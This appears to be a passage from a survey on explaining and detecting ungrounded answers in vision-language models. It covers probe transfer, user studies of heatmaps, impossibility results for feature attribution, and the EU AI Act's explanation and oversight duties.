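Probes on hidden states can fail completely when moved to another model. *CHORD* (2026) moved three kinds of trained detector between Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3, all text models with about 8 billion parameters, and accuracy dropped to nearly random. The models' hidden states have the same length, but each model learns to use the coordinates differently, so a probe's weights are of little use in another model. Attention features probably transfer better because "attention to the image" means the same thing in every model.

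*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes generalise well across text models, which seems to contradict this, but there the probe stays with its original model, which reads what another model has written. A company could monitor a closed model this way by giving the image and the closed model's answer to an open model with a probe. The probe would show whether the open model finds support for the answer, not whether the closed model used the image.

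*UHP Detection* (2026) needs only a model's outputs. It runs the model 10 or 11 times per answer and passes the results to a small classifier, which must be trained once for each vision-language model. The method still worked fairly well when trained on one benchmark and tested on another, but it handles only yes-or-no questions.

Whenever the model or data changes, someone has to label a fresh sample of answers. If 5% of answers are ungrounded, a sample of 1,000 will include about 50 of them, enough to measure a 90% detection rate to within about eight percentage points. The sample has to include answers the detector didn't flag, because any ungrounded answers it missed are among them.

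### Do explanations help people judge an answer?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 people to test whether visual explanations help. In one, participants saw an image classifier's predictions of bird species, each with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. If they were used to detect errors, they would catch 33% of the errors and wrongly flag 28% of the correct predictions. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, they would flag 16 of the wrong answers and 262 of the correct ones.

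In another task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible species and had to pick the right one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is about what guessing would achieve. The heatmaps therefore gave almost no help when people needed it. People's confidence in the prediction was also almost uncorrelated with how well the heatmap located the object, so a better pointing-game score doesn't indicate a more useful heatmap.

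Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the study can't show how much trust the heatmaps added. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, though it focuses mainly on explanations that compare parts of an image with training examples.

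Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, included a group without explanations. They trained some classifiers to rely on a planted shortcut, such as a text tag in the image. To confirm that a classifier relied on the shortcut, they checked that adding it to other images changed the prediction to the class linked to it more than 85% of the time. They asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group was warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings.

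| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who had not been warned, heatmaps lowered the shortcut model's median rating by one point, to 3. That is not a clear rejection, and the median was no lower among heatmap users who had been warned. Only the warned users of TCAV clearly rejected the model. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the investigator affects a prediction, so the investigator must already have a suspicion to test.

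Heatmaps also raised false alarms. On dog photographs with a tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the model that did not. An auditor could not have told from a bright tag which model relied on it, but adding and removing the tag would have shown this. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), using a different measure, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Even if they contain this information, a person still has to notice it.

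More recent results are better when the explanation gives people something to check. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, studied users who can't see the image, such as blind people asking about a photograph. They broke a model's written explanation into claims and had GPT-4o check each one against the image. The share of confirmed claims is the explanation's Visual Fidelity. A second score, Contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. If an explanation supports "noon" with a probability of 0.98 but also "afternoon" with 0.72, and hardly supports the other options, its Contrastiveness is 0.98 divided by the total for all the options, or about 0.57.

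Participants saw a question, an answer and an explanation, but no image. On everyday photographs, also showing them the product of the two scores raised their accuracy at judging the answer by 11.1 percentage points and reduced the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Random scores did not produce this benefit. Telling people which claims had failed worked at least as well as showing them the Visual Fidelity score. The method needs only text from the answering model, plus one call to another model to write the questions and one to check each claim.

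As with other checks of written explanations, a high score doesn't show that the model used the details it mentions. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether to trust the answer.

Participants in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) could also use visual explanations to tell right answers from wrong ones. The questions were about documents, and participants could often read the answer in the highlighted region. They said they would double-check answers with strong evidence, but the study did not test whether they would do so at work.

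### What attribution methods cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. "Complete" means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline, such as a black image. "Linear" means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

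Suppose two models' scores depend only on x, the visibility of a racket, which runs from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the photograph. In model A, the score rises from 0 to 0.8 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays at 0.8. In model B, the score stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 0.8 at x = 1. Completeness gives the racket an attribution of 0.8 in both models, but dimming the racket slightly in the photograph changes only model B's score.

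The theorem says that no test based only on such attributions can reliably distinguish two kinds of behaviour near a given input:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the test correctly identifies each kind of behaviour, and random guessing already makes them sum to 1. The proof assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood and that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can easily represent.

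Both rates are for the worst case among all possible models, and trained models might be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. On images, integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to random guessing at predicting the effects of changing a pixel. Single pixels are a harsh test, though, since an auditor usually asks about whole regions.

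The theorem also concerns small changes to the input, while a deletion test removes a whole region. In both models above, removing the racket lowers the score by 0.8, as the attribution suggests. With more features, the attribution may not match the effect of a deletion. For example, if either of two rackets is enough for a "yes", Shapley values give credit to both, although removing only one changes nothing.

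*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features and proposes networks that predict from such groups. Such networks may help people who design new models, but not an auditor who must check an existing one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Neighbouring image patches are often strongly correlated, so their ranking may change when a developer retrains the model, even if accuracy stays the same.

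Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. For grounding, that means editing the image region and recording the model's answer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation.

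Ky and colleagues cite the right to explanation as a reason to test heatmaps, but Article 86 doesn't require a heatmap or a test of faithfulness. A bank could meet much of the requirement by explaining how an income figure its system read from a scanned form affected the loan decision. Article 14 is closer to the subject of the user studies because it requires that human overseers be able to interpret a high-risk system's output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

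Whoever supplies an explanation can manipulate it. The computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg argued in a talk that laws guaranteeing a right to explanation overlook this when a company's interests conflict with those of the person affected (reported in Jessica Hullman, 2023, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*).

The EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the delay covers stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Their duties now start on 2 December 2027, and duties for high-risk systems in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

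It is less clear whether the right to explanation in Article 86 has also been delayed. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the original proposal as a delay to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the right may have little practical effect until those rules apply. Even then, it would rarely help a patient who wants to know why a model misread an X-ray, because Article 86 covers stand-alone high-risk systems and X-ray software usually counts as a medical device.
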